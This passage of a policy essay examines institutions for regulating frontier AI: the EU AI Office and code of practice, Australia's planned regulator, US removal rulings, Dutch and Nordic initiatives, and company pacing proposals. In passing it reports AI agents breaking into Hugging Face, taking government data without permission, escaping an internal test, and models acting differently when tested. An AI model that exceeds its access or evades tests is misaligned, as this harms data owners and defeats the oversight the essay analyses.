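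Parliament could limit the problem by writing the acceptable level of risk into law, along with deadlines and a duty to publish reasons. Politicians would then decide how cautious the country should be, and the regulator would decide whether a particular model met the standard. Nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk precisely enough to apply such a rule automatically, but published reasons would let critics check whether the regulator was applying the same standard to every company.

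### When a president can dismiss the regulator

US law no longer gives regulators much protection from the president. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed dismissal only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which dozens of similar commissions had relied.

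The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. This power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies on the government's behalf. A frontier AI regulator would need most of these powers, so the president could probably remove its leaders at will, whatever term the law set.

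The ruling dealt only with the FTC, but it also makes the NRC commissioners' protection from removal legally doubtful. Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Federal Reserve is an exception, as the court blocked Trump's attempt to remove one of its governors on the day of the Slaughter ruling. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve ruling as a narrow one about the governor's chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could hardly claim.

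Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that included the minority party. For AI, the effect would depend on what happens when the commission cannot decide. A president who wanted to disable the commission could dismiss so many members that too few remained to vote. Releases would then stop if developers needed approval before releasing a model, but could continue if developers were free to release models unless the commission objected. Requiring approval would therefore protect the public better against such a president.

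None of the failures at Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse, Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon or Boeing came from a president dismissing a cautious regulator, so protection from dismissal would not have been enough to prevent them. But Majone's argument depends on companies believing that the regulator will hold firm, and they have less reason to believe it if a chief executive could get a commissioner dismissed by calling the president.

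The ruling does not bind European countries, which can still protect their regulators by law. It still matters to them because most of the leading AI developers are American. If the US government will not stop a dangerous model, European regulators can keep it off their own markets but cannot prevent its development.

### Would a central regulator become a target?

Ball's more fundamental objection is that a central AI regulator would be a "chokepoint" for special interests. The professions that AI threatens could all lobby the same agency to slow AI down or make it less useful, for example by requiring a licensed lawyer to review a chatbot's legal advice. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, but that politicians would be tempted to pass them to an agency that claimed to be purely technical.

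He proposes that the government instead license several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete, and the government would oversee them to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

Ball's worry about professions is realistic. On 10 November 2026 the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) welcomed the Australian government's plan for an AI safety regulator. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, ACTU argued that a recent security breach proved that AI companies could not regulate themselves, and that the plan was more urgent because the airline Qantas had announced 850 job cuts that day. Unions have every right to fight for those jobs, but a regulator that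 also tried to protect them would have less time for catastrophic risk.

A narrow mandate would answer much of the objection. The law could limit the regulator to considering large-scale harm, and forbid it to block a model because of the model's effect on employment or competing businesses. The social partners could negotiate about jobs in other forums, where they have more experience. Professions could still exaggerate safety fears to protect their incomes, but they would have to produce evidence of danger.

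Private certifiers would also create a conflict of interest if developers could choose among them. A strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one, and the government would need expertise to notice lax certification, which Ball doubts it can acquire. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a public authority relies on checks it cannot judge, although the parallel is only partial because Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing itself and Ball's certifiers would be outside bodies.

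Voluntary participation is a bigger weakness for catastrophic risk. The least careful developer may prefer lawsuits to inspections, particularly as no lawsuit could recover the full cost of the worst disasters. Competition among certifiers might produce better tests, but someone would still need the authority to stop a company that never signed up.

### AI regulators in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body such authority. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

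The fine may be too small to deter a large developer. A company with a turnover of €60 billion would risk at most €1.8 billion, about a tenth of the €17 billion gain in the worked example. The stronger threat is removal from the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the office can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Even this regulator can negotiate before issuing an order. It can open talks with the company, and the European Commission can turn the company's promises into binding commitments, as European competition authorities already do when they settle cases.

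The office used its powers quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies with the most capable models had to answer additional questions. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help uncover what companies know but don't disclose.

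The European AI Office's weak points are independence and staff. It is part of the European Commission, whose *European AI Office* lists both investigating AI companies and promoting the use of AI among the office's tasks. One unit deals with safety and another with innovation. This arrangement is closer to the Atomic Energy Commission before 1974 than to the separation of regulation from promotion that the nuclear convention requires.

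The Commission also has to consider trade. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Commissioners who fear American tariffs might hesitate to withdraw an American model, even if their own experts recommend it. A separate agency would not remove that pressure, but it could publish its safety finding before politicians considered the risk to trade.

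Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems the best use of such a small team.

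Australia is planning an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent took information without permission from a government health statistics website on 18 June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to report incidents quickly, including when a model acted against its developer's intentions.

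The standards would also require companies to allow independent assessment of their models (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). OpenAI has offered to help the government draft the law. Anna-Maria Arabia, head of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supports the standards but argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia attracts the computing power used to train models. If it does, the regulator will know more about the technology, and the country will lose more from a refusal.

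Much remains undecided, including the size of the penalties. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that an office in the prime minister's department will draft the standards and the government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027. The prime minister can reasonably choose the standards, but companies' confidence in them will depend partly on whether the law stops his office from interfering when the regulator applies them to a particular model.

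The US Congress has considered several approaches but has not created a dedicated AI regulator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers shut down a dangerous model. The switch would help only if someone were prepared to order its use. A more ambitious bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to federal tests before release and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

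Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put the tests in the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories have experience with dangerous technology and large computers. But the department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work and runs the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. The bill would therefore make one agency responsible for both promoting and overseeing AI, as the Commission was for nuclear power until Congress separated the two roles in 1974.

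The president cannot dismiss state officials. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's elected attorney general can enforce it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

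## What have Dutch and Nordic institutions done about AI so far?

Dutch and Nordic governments have negotiated with employers and unions mainly about AI's effects on work, while ministers, diplomats and appointed experts have dealt with the most serious dangers, such as bioweapons and the loss of control over AI systems. The split is clearest in Norway, which took up both subjects within eight weeks in autumn 2026. Neither effort has yet produced a binding rule for frontier developers.

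### The Dutch council's advice

The Dutch government asked the Social and Economic Council (SER) how AI would affect productivity, the quality of work, jobs and incomes, and what the country needed to do to benefit from it. The council of employers, unions and independent experts answered in May 2025. The SER's *AI and Work* (2025) makes four main recommendations:

| Recommendation | Main proposals |
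|---|---|
| Invest in AI and its adoption | Raise research spending, including on AI, to 3 percent of GDP; make more venture capital available; help small firms start using AI |
| Put decent work at the centre | Involve employees earlier than the law requires; give the people who supervise AI enough time, skill and authority |
| Keep learning | Train workers and people without jobs; monitor AI's effects more closely |
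| Prepare for effects on incomes | Study whether social security and taxes could cope with sudden job losses or a shift of income from workers to owners |

This is a typical corporatist bargain. Employers would get public investment and clearer guidance on the law, while workers would get an early say and a share of the gains "in time and money". The council warns that employees who don't trust an AI system may use it badly or not at all, in which case neither side would benefit from higher productivity.

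The council's English summary does not mention catastrophic risk. The dangers it discusses include recruitment software that favours men and warehouse systems that constantly give workers instructions. The council argues that many risks come from how people choose to develop and use AI rather than from the technology itself. This makes sense for warehouse software, because an employer can slow the instructions down. But even an employer who makes every choice well is exposed if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

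This silence is weak evidence of what the council's members think about catastrophe, because the government had asked them about work and the economy. They also left out AI's environmental effects, which they called very important but beyond the scope of the advice. The request does show that the government thought employers and unions should help with the part of AI policy that concerns work and the economy.

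The advice also dated quickly. In May 2025 the council described AI agents as assistants that might order groceries or book a holiday. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the council promised to discuss AI's effects on the economy and labour market every year and send its conclusions to ministries. If its members agreed to widen the subject, it could use these discussions to consider larger risks without waiting for another request.

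The advice comes closest to addressing developers' own conduct in its discussion of software updates. A Dutch employer is responsible for using the systems it buys safely, but the supplier can change how a system behaves after the sale. The council asks whether employers could make agreements with suppliers about such changes, or switch off particular functions. It leaves the question to further government studies.

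### Norway's AI agreement

On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian government signed an agreement on AI at work with the country's eight main employer and employee organisations. The employee organisations are LO, Unio, Akademikerne and YS, and the employer organisations are NHO, Virke, Spekter and KS, which acts for local government (Bevanger, 2026, *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*). According to Bevanger, the agreement was the first national one of its kind in the Nordic countries.

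The agreement runs until 31 December 2029. Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026), which summarises the government's press release, reports that the parties will cooperate on productivity and skills. They will also try to prevent AI from worsening working conditions or pushing people out of work. The stated aim is for businesses, employees and society to share the benefits.

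A coordination group will follow up on the agreement. Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) reports that the group's members are the signatories, government agencies and researchers who know about AI and working life. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance leads the work and provides the secretariat. The membership is similar to that of the group behind Norway's yearly study of offshore risk.

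No AI developer signed the agreement, and it probably binds its signatories only loosely. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* and the deputy chair of KS both call it an *intensjonsavtale*, a letter of intent. Such documents normally record what the parties plan to do, without giving any of them a right to sue the others. Employers' enforceable duties come from the Working Environment Act and the existing rules on employee participation, on which the agreement builds.

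A letter of intent can still change behaviour when the parties meet regularly and can embarrass one another. The first thing to watch is whether employers consult their staff more. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, which represents people with higher education, one in four respondents said that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI. The other three-quarters did not necessarily have good experiences, since some may not have known. Akademikerne could repeat the question before 2029 to see whether the answer has changed.

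LO, the largest union confederation, has not yet named any measures. In Håbrekke (2026), *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*, its deputy leader, Henriette Jevnaker, argues that the rules of Norwegian working life must apply to technology giants too. She wants the agreement to protect privacy, collective agreements and safety at work, and to ensure that nobody sets other laws aside for AI. Asked how it would help the occupations most exposed to AI, she said it was too early to discuss concrete measures.

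### What unions ask for

Norwegian unions mostly want influence over how employers use AI. HK Norge's *Kunstig intelligens i arbeidslivet*, a guide for union representatives and safety delegates in shops and offices, argues that AI changes the balance of power at work. The Why Not Lab's *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen*, a checklist for employers and union representatives, has 27 questions on eight topics, including supplier contracts, privacy, the right to complain and employers' duties when AI disrupts jobs.

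The unions have also paid for research. Akademikerne commissioned the institute SINTEF to study how AI affects knowledge workers in private companies and the public sector. The resulting study, *Kunstig intelligens i kunnskapsarbeid og samspillet med den norske modellen* (Kamsvåg, Andersen and Landmark, 2025), examines changes in these workers' tasks and methods, and the consequences for the central values of Norwegian working life. A union that can commission a 128-page study could also hire people to assess frontier models, though such people are much scarcer than workplace researchers.

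Swedish unions have similar priorities. They argue that new AI tools change how employers manage and monitor work, so employers should not treat them as ordinary technical upgrades. Stian Bragtvedt, a Norwegian researcher who studies AI and algorithmic management, gives these demands some support. He told Håbrekke that AI will work well in the workplace only if employees have a say in decisions and the knowledge to use it.

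The checklist's eight topics do not include catastrophic risk, and the Norwegian union leaders did not raise it in their published comments on the agreement. They were answering questions about AI at work, so the omission doesn't prove that they ignore the danger. Australia's union federation went further by welcoming a national AI safety regulator, but it too linked the plan to job losses.

Norwegian unions' experience with safety delegates would be useful here, but most Norwegian employers buy their AI systems from abroad. A delegate can object to a system's use in a hospital or office but has no influence over how the developer trained it.

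### The call for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has spoken about frontier AI in much stronger terms than those in the workplace agreement. In mid-September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of development, Støre compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. He argued that the government would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was in close contact with colleagues in other countries. A Norwegian government can intervene directly against an arms company in Norway, but it needs other governments' help to intervene against an American AI developer.

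On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It warns of serious risks to safety and security, and notes that capable systems have recently got around the safeguards meant to contain them during tests. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), puts the number of leaders at the launch at 22, from 20 countries including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands.

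The leaders want mandatory safety tests for frontier models and shared incident reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also raise the possibility of a UN-backed international oversight body. By the next day, the supporters included leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

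Less than a week passed between Støre's public comparison with arms makers and a text with 22 signatories. The SER could not produce an opinion that quickly. But the leaders had an easier task, because a call for mandatory tests places no burden on anyone until a government writes the law, pays for the testers and refuses a model that fails. Companies have the most reason to resist those steps.

Norway has at least kept the subject on its agenda. On 6 November its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will use the position to follow up the September call.

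At the same meeting, the Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed that their region relied too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. That dependence could also limit what they can do about safety, because a government whose hospitals and tax office run on one company's model will find it hard to ban that model, even if it fails a safety test.

### Norway's expert group

Norway also wants advice on what to do at home. On 13 November 2026, Micaelsen's ministry appointed an expert group to assess how AI could affect the country's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Jørgenrud (2026) writes in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that the government is taking the most extreme scenarios seriously, from bioweapons to technology that gets completely out of control.

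The group has eight members and must report by 1 March 2027, according to Teige's *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (2026). Its chair is Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University who also directs the research centre SimulaMet. He has led government committees on digital vulnerability and on national control of infrastructure, according to Jørgenrud's *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler* (2026). The government will use the advice for a new AI strategy and a revised national security strategy, both due in the first half of 2027.

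The ministry set this up as a group of experts, whereas it made the workplace agreement with organisations that speak for their members. Some of the eight experts may have worked for a union or an employer, but the group would be tripartite only if the organisations chose the experts and could hold them to account.

The format has advantages for this subject. Eight people can meet at short notice, and a government can give them security clearance more easily than it can clear the boards of eight large organisations. None of the members would lose a bonus or job for recommending strict rules.

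But a small group chosen by the government can miss what outsiders would notice, as experts did at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory and in Groningen. Norway's group would be better protected against such mistakes if it published its reasoning, including where its members disagreed.

It is also unclear how much Norway could act on the advice. Jørgenrud asked Micaelsen whether the country might adopt stricter AI rules than the EU's. Norway is outside the EU but follows most of its market rules through the European Economic Area, so stricter national rules could conflict with the common market. Developers could also respond to such rules by leaving Norway, a market of fewer than six million people.

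### The Netherlands and the other Nordic countries

The Netherlands also deals with frontier risk mainly through the cabinet. It joined the September call at the launch and published the text. The cabinet answered questions from parliament about advanced AI in October, presented a vision for AI on 6 November, and plans an AI safety institute.

The institute could matter more than either of the two documents if it employs people who can test models themselves. Without them, it would have to rely on developers' reports or foreign institutes. It should also answer to a ministry that isn't responsible for attracting AI companies, given how the Ministry of Economic Affairs handled gas extraction.

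Much like Norway, Finland combines diplomacy with expert advice. In September 2026 it was setting up an expert group on AI security, according to *Финляндия создаёт экспертную группу по ИИ-безопасности* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Foreign minister Elina Valtonen said that AI was changing the balance of power between states. This is a reason to treat AI as a national security matter, and unions and employers have traditionally had little influence over national security.

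Sweden published its first comprehensive AI strategy in February 2026. Its social partners have mostly handled AI through existing collective agreements and through transition agreements, which help people who lose their jobs find new ones. Denmark joined the September call. Bevanger found no plans for a national tripartite agreement on AI in any Nordic country except Norway.

Sweden, Denmark and Finland are EU members, so their unions are also looking to the EU's AI Act. It will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, a category that includes software for recruiting or assessing staff. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on how it is used. The European AI Office enforces separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and unions have no role in its decisions.

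### How complete is the split?

The main initiatives largely fit the pattern of negotiating about work while leaving catastrophic risk to others.

| Initiative | Who made or joined it | Main subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER advice, May 2025 | Employers, unions and independent experts | Work and the economy | Advice to the Dutch government |
| Call for control, September 2026 | Heads of state and government | Frontier AI | Political appeal |
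| Norwegian AI agreement, October 2026 | Government, employers and unions | AI at work | Letter of intent |
| Norwegian expert group, November 2026 | Experts appointed by a ministry | National security, including loss of control | Advice to the Norwegian government |

One important exception is the declaration on cooperation in national crises, which the same eight Norwegian organisations signed in May 2026, four months before the AI agreement. Under the declaration, the parties are also to use the labour minister's council with the social partners to evaluate how they worked together and to learn from each crisis. The Norwegian Government and the organisations agreed that all parties are responsible for raising relevant subjects.

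An AI system that disabled the power grid would presumably count as a national crisis, so Norwegian unions and employers could ask to discuss that danger now, without waiting for the government to invite them. If they don't, the split is partly their choice.

There are good reasons to keep the two efforts partly separate. The developers are abroad, some of the evidence is secret, and unions know more about offices and hospitals than about bioweapons. But the efforts can also conflict. Micaelsen's ministry leads the follow-up to an agreement meant to help organisations adopt AI quickly and safely, and it also appointed the group that will assess whether AI threatens the country. Unlike the Dutch ministry responsible for Groningen, it has no gas revenue to protect, but it will have to defend both policies.

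Adoption also makes it more expensive for a government to withdraw an AI model. If each business using the model would lose €50,000, a withdrawal would cost €50 million with 1,000 such businesses and €1 billion with 20,000. The businesses resemble the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Firms could reduce the cost by making sure they can switch to another model, which the parties to the Norwegian agreement could reasonably negotiate.

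The coordination group could also help with safety by collecting incident reports and passing them to Lysne's experts, much as Norway's offshore industry pools reports of near misses. The September call asks for shared reporting of incidents, and employees in thousands of workplaces may see an AI system evade an instruction or use access it shouldn't have. Collecting their reports would fit the group's announced tasks, which include sharing experience of responsible use. The group would have to start almost immediately for the reports to reach the experts before March.

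## Can frontier AI companies be bound by negotiated rules?

Frontier AI companies have already accepted negotiated safety rules, but only one important set, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a law behind it. Most of the leading American developers signed that code in 2025. Corporatist bargains have held when organisations could commit their members, the government was ready to legislate, the parties needed one another for decades, they had time to negotiate, and companies could not easily leave. In Europe, frontier AI meets the condition on legislation fairly well but falls short on most of the others.

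### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. It left the details to a code of practice. Companies negotiated the code under threat of legislation, because the European Commission could impose common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate.

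The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work and write the Code of Practice. One of them, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on three drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025.

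The experts' job resembled that of the Crown-appointed members of the Dutch Social and Economic Council (SER). But the other participants had no vote on the text, and no association promised that its members would comply. The process was an open consultation, after which each company decided for itself whether to sign.

Model developers got their own workshops with the experts. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies a structural advantage. Reporters Without Borders had already left the talks over the industry's influence.

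The experts had good reason to meet developers separately, since they needed to know which tests were feasible. But when a regulator relies on separate meetings with a company for information, the company can mislead it by choosing what to reveal. Letting a few union or public-interest experts sit in on the workshops would have been an easy safeguard.

Companies also complained. Meta said the code went far beyond the AI Act. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in much of the Act. Mistral signed the code anyway a few weeks later.

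### How the safety chapter changed

The first draft named six systemic risks, but the final version names only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Companies must also look for other risks themselves. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested after the third draft made it optional to assess several threats to fundamental rights.

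The narrowing left most catastrophic risks on the list, but removed an important one, the automation of AI research. The first draft treated it as a risk in its own right, while the final version only includes it among many capabilities that companies should examine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now considers this automation the main reason AI has sped up since the summer of 2026 (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

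The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of the riskiest models, and the final chapter has 10. The drop is a poor measure of how much the code weakened, because the experts merged some commitments. The third draft left out key performance indicators, which could have helped outsiders judge whether a company was meeting its commitments. The experts tightened the reporting duties instead.

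The code's most serious weakness for catastrophic risk is that each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. The company must define that level in advance, justify it, and hold back any model that exceeds it. In the earlier worked example, a company that counted only its own losses would refuse to release a model if the chance of disaster was above 1.7 percent, while a body that counted all harm would refuse above 0.034 percent. Either could write a clear and consistent safety policy around its threshold. The AI Office would have to challenge the company's figure, but the code gives the office no figure to compare it with.

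The code requires outside experts to evaluate the riskiest models. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Since very few people can do this work, the second exemption could become common.

Companies must also report serious incidents, within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure and within five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had signed the code almost a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Yet Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI may not have broken the code, since the agents were running in an internal test that the reporting duty may not have covered, but the result is discouraging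 for a system meant to give early warning.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic signed all three chapters, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company to have refused, and three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed either.

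A company that refuses to sign the code of practice is still bound by the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must show compliance by other means. Signing mainly settles what counts as proof, and the Commission also promises signatories more trust. This gives a government a strong bargaining position, because companies that refuse to sign face the same law with less guidance.

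Dutch labour law offers a stronger tool. The labour minister can extend a collective agreement to every employer in an industry, including those who never signed, if the agreement already covers a clear majority of the workers. The AI Act lets the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but it does not specify how this would affect a company that refused to sign.

Since the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, companies have had less room to treat the code as symbolic. Mätzler, who represents AI developers, found the office very cooperative before that date. He thinks its first formal requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or met its requirements another way. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

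The AI Office chairs a taskforce where the signatories meet to agree on how to apply the code. It could become something like Norway's forum on offshore rules, where the parties meet often enough to notice who keeps their promises. But the Norwegian forum includes unions, whereas the taskforce is for companies that signed.

The threat behind the code could still weaken. The US government objected to the code while the experts were writing it. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. It did not postpone the rules for frontier models, but developers have seen that it can change its deadlines.

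### Promises without a law

The industry's own organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This is useful, and companies may be more open with one another than with a regulator. But the Forum cannot order a member to delay a model, and a company that dislikes its standards can leave without losing its right to do business.

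Governments have obtained broader promises, which are no easier to enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves".

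Six weeks later President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries, including the Netherlands, Norway and Finland, as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists ten companies, six countries and four civil-society groups. Neither list includes a union or an employers' federation.

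The US treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The table shows how some of the main developers have responded to the three agreements.

| Developer | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
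| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Meta accepted only the agreement that its own government had asked for. Google signed that agreement and the code, which was backed by a law, but not the Paris Call, which was neither backed by a law nor requested by Google's government. Three agreements are too few to prove that companies respond mainly to governments that can hurt them, but these choices are what we would expect if they do.

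The Paris Call's most useful promise is that developers will have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This would cover tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. The signatories also promise to protect whistleblowers and publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations.

The declaration's qualifications weaken it. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that allows little outside testing today could carry on as before and still claim to comply. The governments and companies will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, but they set no date for deciding. They also did not agree on a common limit to risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

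### The companies' own proposals

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model predicts text one piece at a time by giving each possible next piece a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1 in 4 would reduce its perplexity to 4, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

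Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks publishing them put the company at a real disadvantage, because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's figures and a warning about using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. A company could stop just short of the limit and then use more reinforcement learning to make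 the model as powerful as it liked.

The exchange still brings the industry closer to a set of figures both sides accept, which wage negotiators take for granted. To turn the figures into a rule, the companies would have to agree on the limit, who checks it, and what happens to a company that crosses it. They would also have to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of training.

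OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, supports limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads this as a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit can be adjusted and still be a limit, as speed limits that vary with road conditions are. But the criticism would be fair for any version in which each company decides for itself when safety methods have improved.

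Anthropic has gone further in admitting outsiders. In September Amodei promised independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with them. He compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have a legal right to be there, but Anthropic could withdraw the evaluators' access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that voluntary steps are not enough and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from building its own successors without adequate human control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

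An agreement to slow down might also be illegal without a government's help, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination face this difficulty. It arose with the Dutch Energy Agreement of 2013, under which power companies were to close five old coal plants. The competition authority objected that the deal would cost electricity consumers more than the cleaner air was worth. The government then closed the plants by tightening their legal efficiency requirements.

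Competition law seldom obstructs pay negotiations between unions and employers. In a 1999 case about a Dutch pension fund, the European Court of Justice held that collective agreements to improve working conditions fall outside competition law. An agreement among AI developers about the power of their models would need a separate exemption.

### Who speaks for the staff?

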